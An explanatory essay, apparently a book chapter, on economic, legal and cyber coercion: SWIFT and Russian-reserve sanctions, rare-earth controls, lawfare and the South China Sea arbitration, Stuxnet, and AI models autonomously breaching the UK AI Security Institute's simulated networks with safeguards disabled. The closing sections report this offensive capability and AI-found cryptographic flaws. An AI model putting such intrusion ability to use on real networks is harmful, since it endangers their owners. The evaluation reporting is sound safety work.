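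Iran had expected sanctions, but apparently not ones that worked through banks. From about 2003, thousands of Iranian businesses had set up in Dubai to buy foreign goods and ship them across the Gulf. By 2007 this trade was worth more than $14 billion a year. It got around governments that refused to sell to Iran, but it helped less when banks refused to handle the payments, and merchants increasingly had to pay for imports in advance and in cash. In 2008 Iran's departing finance minister complained of a "breathtaking game of chess" with the Treasury.

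Levey had the idea while reading a newspaper over breakfast, and any other reader of that newspaper could have had it too. But an equally clever official in a country without a major financial centre could have done very little with the idea.

### Iran and SWIFT, 2012

American law did not prohibit SWIFT, a Belgian company, from serving Iranian banks. In January 2012 a pressure group led by former American diplomats wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have let the American government sanction SWIFT. The European Union, also worried about the nuclear programme, acted first. On 15 March *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) added one paragraph to the EU's existing sanctions, making it illegal to supply "specialised financial messaging services" to the Iranian banks on its list. Two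 days later SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT's chief executive called the step unprecedented.

The exclusion from SWIFT came on top of other measures. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that paid for it, unless their countries steadily bought less. In *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*, a 2016 speech, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said that Iran's oil exports fell by 60 per cent and that the sanctions blocked nearly all of its central bank's foreign reserves, worth roughly $100 billion. The Iranian currency lost about half its value on the open market in 2012. Nobody can say how much of this the exclusion alone caused, and Iran's economy was already in trouble.

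Iran adapted by using money changers and middlemen. It accepted rupees for oil sold to India, and it used the Turkish lira it earned from selling gas to buy gold, which it could move without a bank. These methods kept some trade going but were expensive. In 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme, and in 2015 it accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief that included reconnecting its banks.

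In 2018 President Trump left the agreement and demanded that SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks again. This time the European Union objected, but SWIFT complied, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman argue that in 2012 the United States would have struggled to act alone against united European opposition. The events of 2018, which they also describe, suggest that being able to threaten the people who run a hub matters more than having legal authority over it. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate company to handle trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, for medical supplies, before closing in 2023.

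### The Russian reserves, 2022–2026

A central bank keeps reserves of foreign money to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* puts the Bank of Russia's reserves at $630 billion at the end of January 2022. Most were deposits and bonds at institutions abroad, so they existed as entries in those institutions' records.

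Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later the European Union banned transactions involving the reserves of Russia's central bank by amending a regulation it had passed in 2014 over Crimea, and the US Treasury did much the same under emergency powers. According to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), the G7 countries and the EU froze about €260 billion ($300 billion), so Russia lost the use of nearly half its reserves. Russia remained the legal owner, but the governments made it a crime to move the money. *How Sanctions on Russia Will Alter Global Payments Flows* (Greene, 2022) describes how the EU also had seven Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT. The EU spared other banks partly so that European countries could keep paying for Russian gas.

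The United States had frozen other countries' money before, including Iran's in 1979, but nobody had done it to such a large economy. Russia had prepared for sanctions by selling most of its dollar assets and buying gold and yuan, but it had not moved its euros. That March, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said nobody forecasting Western sanctions had imagined the freeze. He may have been right, but Russian officials had more likely thought of it and dismissed it, as the French staff had done with an attack through the Ardennes.

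The rouble lost about a third of its value in two weeks. The Bank of Russia raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent and restricted transfers abroad, and the government ordered exporters to exchange 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles. By late April the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. Oil and gas were expensive and Europe was still buying them, so Russia earned over $200 billion more from abroad in 2022 than it paid out, which replaced about two-thirds of the foreign reserves that sanctions had frozen.

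Since then the argument has been about who gets the money. About €210 billion of it is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. As Russia's bonds matured, the proceeds accumulated there as cash, and the EU has given much of the interest to Ukraine. Until December 2025 the member states had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. They then made the freeze indefinite by majority vote, using a treaty article meant for economic emergencies. That month they also considered lending Ukraine the money itself, but Belgium feared it would be liable if Russia won in court. They agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

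Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to its accounts (RIA Novosti, *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов*, 2026). That November its chief executive warned that transferring about €185 billion of this, more than 80 per cent of Euroclear's balance sheet, to another body could bankrupt it (Moskva 24, *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ*, 2026). If Euroclear handed over the cash but still owed it to the Bank of Russia, it could not repay the bank.

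In 2025 the Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow for about €200 billion. In July 2026 the EU changed its rules so that European courts can forbid a claimant to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU. According to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026), the bank suspects Euroclear of arranging this change with EU officials and has asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff for the documents.

### China's rare-earth controls

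*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence broadly enough to cover any actor that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. China holds such a position in the supply of rare earths, 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and other parts. The ores exist in many countries, but China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

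In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. Chinese magnet exports fell by about three-quarters in two months, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. In October, China added five more elements and extended its rules to foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Under these rules, a German factory might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to South Korea. The United States had long applied similar rules to semiconductors, including the chips that run AI.

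President Trump responded by threatening an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Three weeks later he met President Xi and both backed down. China suspended the October rules for a year, while the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) links the extension to a meeting that the two presidents were about to hold. The April licences remain in force. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, although it still forbids sales to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

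Farrell and Newman had predicted that targeted states would look for hubs of their own to use. China's choice was also predictable, because it had held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. Japan then paid for mining and processing elsewhere, and over the next decade reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 to 60 per cent. A refinery is expensive and takes years to build, but one determined buyer can pay for it. Replacing SWIFT would require thousands of banks to agree to move, even though the software is comparatively cheap.

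### How often sanctions achieve their aims

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007). They scored 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War from one to four on how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. By this measure, 34 per cent succeeded. The rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy, and about a fifth when it was to stop a military adventure.

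In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) reexamined an earlier version of the list, which had 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. In 18 of the others, he argued, military force had decided the outcome. His standard is harsh, because sanctions can contribute to a result without producing it alone. Like the studies of nuclear threats, both counts also leave out most cases in which a threat was enough. Most of the cases they include are ordinary embargoes, in which states closed their own markets, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a state closes a hub that the whole world uses.

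The newer cases roughly fit the older pattern. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, which was a large concession but did not threaten the government's survival. China's October rules brought a limited concession within weeks. Russia would have had to abandon a war, and it was still fighting more than three years after the freeze. Western governments also had other aims and did better at some of them, such as making the war more expensive for Russia.

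Lew concluded that sanctions work only if the target believes they will end when it complies. A critic at the Cato Institute who disagreed with him about much else accepted this point. In 2018, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement. Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the agreed limits, and other governments had less reason to trust an American offer of sanctions relief.

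### Do sanctions drive others to build ways round?

The officials who built this system worried that using it would weaken it. Lew warned in 2016 that if the United States used sanctions too freely, foreigners would look for ways to avoid the dollar altogether. President Putin had made the same point in 2014, when he said the Americans were cutting off the branch they were sitting on. Russia soon built its own financial messaging system, and China has one for payments in yuan.

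The Becker Friedman Institute's researchers tested this by finding which currency gave banks the shortest chain of correspondents to foreign banks. In 2021 the dollar or the euro gave Belarusian banks the shortest route to more than 80 per cent of foreign institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the dollar and the euro together accounted for less than half, and the yuan for about 20 per cent, more than the dollar alone. The same shift happened in Russia, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan, even among unsanctioned banks, because cautious foreign correspondents had dropped them too.

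Outside those four countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point. So far, sanctions have driven mainly their targets away from the dollar. This is still a loss for Washington, because a country that can already manage without dollars is harder to threaten again. Farrell and Newman think the greater danger is that European allies will leave, since they control other hubs and could build alternatives that people would use. The failure of the European company for trade with Iran suggests how hard that would be, although it was meant to rescue trade with one sanctioned country, and its founders' own banks had little to gain from joining.

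## Law and political framing as weapons

The sanctions on Iran and Russia worked through companies that had to obey the law. Law can also be useful against an opponent whom no court can punish, because voters, allies and neutral governments care whether a war or a territorial claim is lawful. If they come to see an act as a crime, the opponent is worse off for committing it, even though nobody has stopped it.

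### Lawfare and the quarrel over the word

Lawfare is the use of law or legal process to gain what would otherwise take force. The word spread after Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer, used it in a conference paper, *Law and Military Interventions* (2001), which defined it as a method of warfare that uses law "as a means of realizing a military objective". He was thinking mainly of opponents too weak to beat American forces in battle. They could instead try to destroy public support for the war by making the United States appear to break the laws of war.

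Dunlap took two examples from the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition believed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad was a command post, and American aircraft bombed it while the families of senior Iraqi officials were sheltering inside. Dunlap considered the attack lawful. But after pictures of the bodies appeared, coalition leaders put the city almost entirely off-limits to their bombers, which Iraq's air defences had never managed to keep out. Pictures of hundreds of burnt-out vehicles on the road out of Kuwait also helped end the war early, and Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard survived.

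Iraq does not seem to have planned either result, but later opponents could copy the effect on purpose. Dunlap cites reports that the Taliban hid heavy weapons in mosques and parked a tank outside the office of the charity CARE. The Americans had to choose between leaving the weapons alone and risking pictures of dead civilians. The US armed forces have included lawyers in the planning of operations since the invasion of Panama in 1989. The lawyers check targets while planners are still choosing them, because a late objection can mean cancelling the flight.

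Dunlap's definition is neutral, but his examples of lawfare are mainly abuses of the law. He also complained of anti-Americanism in international law and called campaigning organisations "self-selected, idiosyncratic interest groups". Critics, many of them human-rights lawyers, objected that the word discredits ordinary legal claims. Their worry was reasonable, because calling a lawsuit lawfare comments on the plaintiff's motive, and a plaintiff with a bad motive can still be right about the law. In 2005 the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy listed judicial processes beside terrorism as a strategy of the weak, while lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay were asking American courts to review their clients' detention. The Supreme Court had already ruled that the courts could hear such cases.

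Dunlap explained in The Washington Times (2007) that by "lawfare" he had meant exploiting "real, perceived, or even orchestrated" violations. Including real violations weakens the definition, because someone who exposes an army's lawbreaking is using the law as its drafters intended, even if the exposure also helps the enemy. The word works better as a neutral description, which would also cover acts that few people mind. In late 2001, for example, the American government bought exclusive rights to one company's satellite pictures of Afghanistan, which kept them from the Taliban without an attack on a satellite.

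### Two Chinese doctrines

Two colonels in the Chinese air force, Qiao and Wang (1999), drew a much broader lesson from the same Gulf War. In *Unrestricted Warfare*, they argued that a country could no longer limit war to armed force, and should use any means that would make an enemy serve its interests. These means included trade, finance, the media and technical standards. They also included "international law warfare", which the book explains only as "seizing the earliest opportunity to set up regulations". Qiao and Wang therefore treated changing the rules, for example by drafting a treaty, as part of war.

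The book hardly deserves its reputation in the West as a Chinese master plan. In a summary, the U.S. Embassy in Beijing called it very abstract and found no concrete prescriptions in it. An army press published it, which suggests that some senior officers approved of it, but their approval would not make it doctrine. Qiao and Wang also define war so broadly that the term explains little. They count the financier George Soros's currency trades as war, and even Chancellor Kohl's use of the Deutsche mark to reunite Germany.

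Qiao said in a newspaper interview that strong countries make the rules, while rising ones break them and exploit loopholes. He said the United States could replace rules that no longer suited it, but had to follow its own rules or nobody would trust it.

China's official doctrine is narrower. According to *The Three Warfares*, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission issued new regulations in late 2003 that made the army's political department responsible for public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare. Mattis (2018) explains in *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective* that public opinion warfare is aimed at the public at home and abroad, and psychological warfare at foreign decision-makers. Legal warfare means building a legal justification for what China does and using Chinese laws to signal its intentions. Chinese officers had admired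 how President George H. W. Bush presented Iraq as the aggressor in 1990 and rallied its Arab neighbours against it. They concluded that success in war increasingly depended on preparing opinion in peacetime.

Mattis thinks foreign analysts pay too much attention to the army, which is only one of many organisations that do this work for the Party. When Chinese forces intercepted the American survey ship *Bowditch*, for instance, the foreign ministry and the Party's propaganda department argued that China was enforcing its own domestic law. Gershaneck and Chan's *Political Warfare against Intervention Forces* describes a similar campaign to isolate Taiwan and discourage the United States from helping it. The legal part matters because foreign governments that accept Taiwan as a Chinese province would find it harder to justify defending it.

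### The South China Sea

Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* places China's conduct in the South China Sea within this doctrine. But the Philippines, by far the weaker side, made the most inventive legal move there.

In 2009 China sent the United Nations a map on which nine dashes enclosed most of the South China Sea. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan have claims inside the line. In 2012, after a long standoff, Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground a little over 200 kilometres from the main Philippine island. The Philippine navy was too weak to take it back. In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified.

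The Philippines could not ask for a ruling on who owned the reefs or where the sea boundary lay, because the convention does not settle who owns land and China had used its right in 2006 to opt out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries. Its lawyers instead asked what kind of object each reef was. A reef that is under water at high tide generally gives its owner no waters. A rock that stays dry gives 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) of territorial sea. Only an island that can sustain human habitation or economic life of its own also gives an exclusive economic zone, in which the owner controls fishing, oil and gas out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). For a single point in open water, the larger zone covers about 278 times the area of the smaller one. If none of the reefs was a full island, China would have no right to most of the sea even if it owned every reef.

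China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about ownership and boundaries. The five arbitrators went ahead without it, as the convention allows. Late in 2013 China also began pumping sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, and within about two years it had created about 13 square kilometres of new land, with three long runways.

On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled for the Philippines on nearly every point. It found no legal basis for Chinese historic rights to the resources inside the dashes, and held that nothing in the Spratlys was large enough or habitable enough to have an exclusive economic zone. The arbitrators judged each reef by its natural condition, so adding sand could not make it an island in law. Mischief Reef, where China had built one of the runways, was naturally under water at high tide and lay in the Philippines' zone, so China had no right to build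 there.

China called the award null and void and kept the runways, which the tribunal had no way to remove. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines twelve days before the award, set it aside for several years in the hope of Chinese investment.

The Philippines has gained mostly support from other governments through the 2016 arbitration award. More than twenty governments have called for China to respect it. The United States adopted its main findings as policy in 2020, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. But the Philippines has not recovered Scarborough Shoal or been able to drill for gas at Reed Bank, which the award places within its exclusive economic zone. China has harbours and radar stations that allow its coast guard to patrol near the Philippine coast all year. In June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb when Chinese crews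 blocked a supply run to Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps a few marines on a grounded ship.

Both governments have continued to use law. In November 2024 the Philippines passed a law defining its maritime zones, and two days later China published the boundaries of the territorial sea it claims around Scarborough Shoal. In September 2025 China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve, although the tribunal had found China responsible for severe damage to coral reefs. In 2026, ten years after the award, the Philippines chairs the regional organisation ASEAN and has made a code of conduct for the sea one of its main aims. The award may have kept China from taking more, but nobody can show that it did. China did not build on Scarborough Shoal after 2016, for example, but a reported warning from President Obama could explain that just as well.

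### Riker, Magnuson and the nerve gas

The Philippines' lawyers won by changing the question. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of skill heresthetic, which he described in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1983) as "the dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". Orators try to change people's minds, whereas herestheticians arrange the choice so that people vote the way they want without changing their opinions.

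This is possible because majorities are often unstable. Suppose three committee members rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each plan would lose to one of the others, so the result depends on who decides what the committee votes on, and when. Körösényi's *Stuck in Escher’s staircase* lists five methods that Riker identified. A politician can add a new alternative, put a new issue on the agenda, change the voting procedure, or vote against his own preference to get a better final result. The fifth method, which Körösényi finds the most interesting, is to add a new dimension, meaning a different standard for judging the existing alternatives.

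Riker's example was Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington State. In 1970 the US Army planned to bring nerve gas to the US mainland from Okinawa, a Japanese island that the United States then governed. The destination was the Umatilla depot in Oregon, according to Cascade PBS's *How Umatilla chemical weapons changed NW history* (2011), though Körösényi gives it as Colorado. Ships would unload the gas at a naval base in Washington, and trains would carry it across the state. Officials told Washington's governor to prepare to evacuate 150,000 people if something went wrong.

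A senator would normally have argued that the shipment endangered his state, and senators from the other side of the country would have sympathised and voted for it. Magnuson argued instead that the president, in his dealings with Japan, had ignored the Senate's right to approve the agreement in advance. Senators who had no view on trains in Washington did have a view on that. The numbers below are invented to show how the argument works:

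| Senators | Judged by local danger | Judged by the Senate's powers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the states at risk | block | block |
| 45 who guard the Senate's powers | allow | block |
| 45 who put the president's policy first | allow | allow |
| Result | 90 to 10 to allow | 55 to 45 to block |

The 45 senators in the middle group decide the vote. They can keep their views on nerve gas and the constitution, and need only change their minds about which of the two the vote concerns. Riker treated voters' preferences as fixed and the situation as changing. Körösényi replies that a politician who changes how much each consideration counts has in effect changed the preferences too, though Magnuson gets the votes he needs under either account.

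The Senate did vote to block the shipment, but Magnuson's argument may not have been the reason. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that in June 1970 the Senate barred the use of funds to move chemical munitions from Okinawa to the United States. It calls the measure the Gravel Amendment, after a senator from Alaska, so Magnuson had help. The governors of Oregon and Washington had also opposed the plan, and protesters in Seattle had lain down in the streets pretending to be dead. Some senators may simply have been afraid of nerve gas, or worried about voters who were afraid of it. Congress made the ban law in January 1971, and the army moved the weapons to Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

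### Why an audience has to agree

A new legal or political framing has an effect only when people whose decisions count accept it. The atomic bomb, by contrast, destroyed Hiroshima even though Japan's physicists had decided that nobody could build one in time. Magnuson needed a majority of the Senate. Kennedy needed other governments to treat his blockade of Cuba as a quarantine, and the Organization of American States backed him the day after he announced it. The Philippines persuaded five arbitrators and many governments, but not China, which controlled the reefs.

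Legitimacy is the belief of the people concerned that a rule or decision is rightful. It is easier to win for a principle that the audience already holds, particularly one that serves its interests. Magnuson chose such a principle. In the Congressional Record (1971), Senator Byrd of Virginia recalls that two years earlier the Senate had approved his bill asking the president to seek the Senate's consent to any change in Okinawa's status. So in 1970 many senators had recently voted for much the same principle, and it gave them more power. China, by contrast, was asking its neighbours to accept a line that would make them lose fish and gas.

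Who makes a legal argument also matters. Chinese officials often point out that the United States, which tells China to obey the Law of the Sea convention, has never ratified it. And a government that wins a case on a general rule may have to follow that rule itself, whereas an engineer can use a discovery against an enemy without being bound by it. The Philippines' test for islands would also shrink the waters that Japan claims around Okinotori, two tiny outcrops in the Pacific that it has encased in concrete.

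These limits are less fixed than physical ones, since people can be persuaded, bribed or frightened into accepting a framing, and can later change their minds. A superhuman AI might be very good at finding framings that suit a given audience, and language models already propose and vote on rules in experimental games. An AI could also supply legal arguments to a government that trusted it, as lawyers did for the Philippines. The government would still have to bring the case, because the convention lets states, not lawyers or programs, do so.

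Opponents can also learn to deal with a clever framing. In another of Riker's cases, Congressman Adam Clayton Powell proposed amending a 1956 bill for federal school aid to deny money to segregated schools. The House accepted his amendment and then rejected the whole bill. Members who wanted both school aid and desegregation could have saved the aid by voting against the amendment, but Riker thought their constituents would not have stood for it. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) points out that when the same issues came up in 1957, the same members did vote against the amendment.

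## Cyberattack, from Stuxnet to attacks found by AI

A cyberattack uses computers to steal, alter or disable what another party depends on, and unlike a legal argument, it doesn't need anyone's agreement to work. Governments had spied on one another through computer networks since the 1980s, but for years few military officers saw networks as a place to fight. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers repeatedly knocked the websites of its government, banks and newspapers offline. In 2010 the American deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, wrote that the Pentagon now treated cyberspace as a domain of warfare, like land, sea, air and space. NATO did the same in 2016. By then, a cyberattack had also caused well-documented physical damage.

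### What Stuxnet did

Stuxnet was a program that broke centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The machines spun uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that Frisch and Peierls had wanted for a bomb. A Belarusian security company discovered the program in June 2010. Two years later the journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built it, in an operation that began under President George W. Bush and continued under Obama. Neither government has admitted this. By Sanger's account, the operation was meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a war and to convince Israeli leaders that they didn't need to bomb the plant. Stuxnet made the centrifuges fail in ways that looked like ordinary faults, so that Iranian engineers would suspect their own parts and workmanship.

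The programming was a small part of the work. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec estimated in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that five to ten core programmers might have needed six months to write Stuxnet. The attackers also had to learn what equipment Iran had installed and how it was arranged, and get their program into a plant with no internet connection. They reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same design, some of which Libya had given up in 2003. An early version was in circulation by 2007, about two years before the best-known damage.

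In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' figures to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Some of those would have failed anyway, because the machines were unreliable and Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year, according to Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014).

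Estimates of the delay vary much more. Obama administration officials told Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, doubted that it had achieved much, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing. The plant made more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. It might have made even more without the attack, but nobody knows how much. The output figures seem to fit a delay of months better than one of two years.

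### Lindsay's argument, and the case against it

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet was evidence against three common beliefs about cyberwar: that networks help weak states against strong ones, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that anonymity makes attackers impossible to deter. Two strong states had attacked a weaker one, and they had needed years of work and first-rate intelligence to achieve a limited result. They had also kept the damage small and secret, which suggests that they were worried about retaliation.

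Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost its makers much more than the defence cost Iran. Much of the expense came from having to learn the details of one particular plant. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, but Natanz is the only place where it is known to have damaged machinery.

Lucas Kello argued in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) that sceptics are wrong to compare cyberattacks with war, because cyberattacks matter for the harm a state can now do without going to war. For American officials, the alternatives to Stuxnet were more sanctions or an air raid, and an air raid could have started a war. Slayton's figures partly support Kello, because she thought both sides valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what they spent.

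Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems who had helped to work out what Stuxnet was for, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have wrecked far more centrifuges at once but held back to stay hidden. Imitators who did not care about being discovered could manage with much less preparation. In 2012, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack took few resources and came from a weaker state, though it did not stop oil production.

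Lindsay seems right about Stuxnet. But one case can't show much about cyberattacks in general, especially since the most successful secret operations are the least likely to become known. His argument also depends heavily on expertise being expensive, and its price can fall.

### The war in Ukraine

Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours in December 2015, and to part of Kyiv for about an hour a year later. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian companies to the rest of the world, including Russia, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) studied five such operations and found that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. The power cuts took many months to prepare and lasted only hours, while NotPetya did far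 more damage but its makers could not control it.

About an hour before Russian troops invaded on 24 February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut the remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. In December 2023 hackers put Ukraine's largest mobile network, with 24 million customers, out of service for days. Neither attack changed the course of the war. Russia did far more damage to the electricity supply with missiles and drones than with cyberattacks. Engineers can often restore software within days, but a large transformer may take a year to replace.

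Ukraine's defenders also made one of the more effective rule changes. A week before the invasion, parliament amended a law that had required the government to keep its data inside the country. Officials then copied the data to computers abroad, with help from American companies. According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, but by then the data no longer depended on that building.

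The war mostly supports Lindsay. But Russia already had missiles and was willing to use them, so it had less need for cyberattacks than a state that wants to do damage without starting a war.

### AI on a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks for them to break into without human help. The hardest so far represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved this network in every completed run. The table adds median times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and results on the institute's earlier networks from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

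| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | | |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
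| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no weakness planted for models to find, and outside experts had reviewed its security. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before. These results came only about seven months after the first success on The Last Ones in April 2026.

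Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse such work, so the public versions would behave differently. The institute still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

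More challenges went unsolved in a separate test that used real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for developers, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using cheap AI models to work faster and try more targets.

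Defenders use AI too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head notes that in one month programmers fixed more than a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. But a fix helps only organisations that install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes another official's argument that attackers can use AI more freely. A criminal can let an AI agent loose on someone else's network, whereas a hospital that does this on its own network risks shutting down equipment that patients need.

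These results weaken the part of Lindsay's argument that depends on the technical work being difficult. A few hundred dollars now buys a kind of research that only skilled teams could do a year ago. The results provide much less evidence about the other difficulties of Stuxnet, such as finding out what was inside Natanz, getting a program into it and predicting how Iran would react.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of secrecy

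Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it relies on problems that experts believe are too hard to solve in any useful time. Most of these problems have never been proved hard, but experts are confident because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Quantum computers could solve some of them quickly, so governments and companies are already moving to "post-quantum" methods that should withstand such machines.

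In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature method that was still under consideration as a standard. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Later discoveries did concern systems in use. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in its notice, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

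Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the codes that internet security relies on, while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, but they do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not say which cryptographic methods are affected, and they are keeping their own methods secret. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

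### Should the research slow down?

The government had already asked the companies to pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The joint statement announced no pause, but Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused, and that new rules might require security clearances and let the government see findings first.

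The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people come to trust codes because they survive attempts to break them. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry figures and independent experts also say that controls would harm national security. Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in the outcome. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, the AI companies want to continue their work, and the NSA can exploit weaknesses its targets don't know about.

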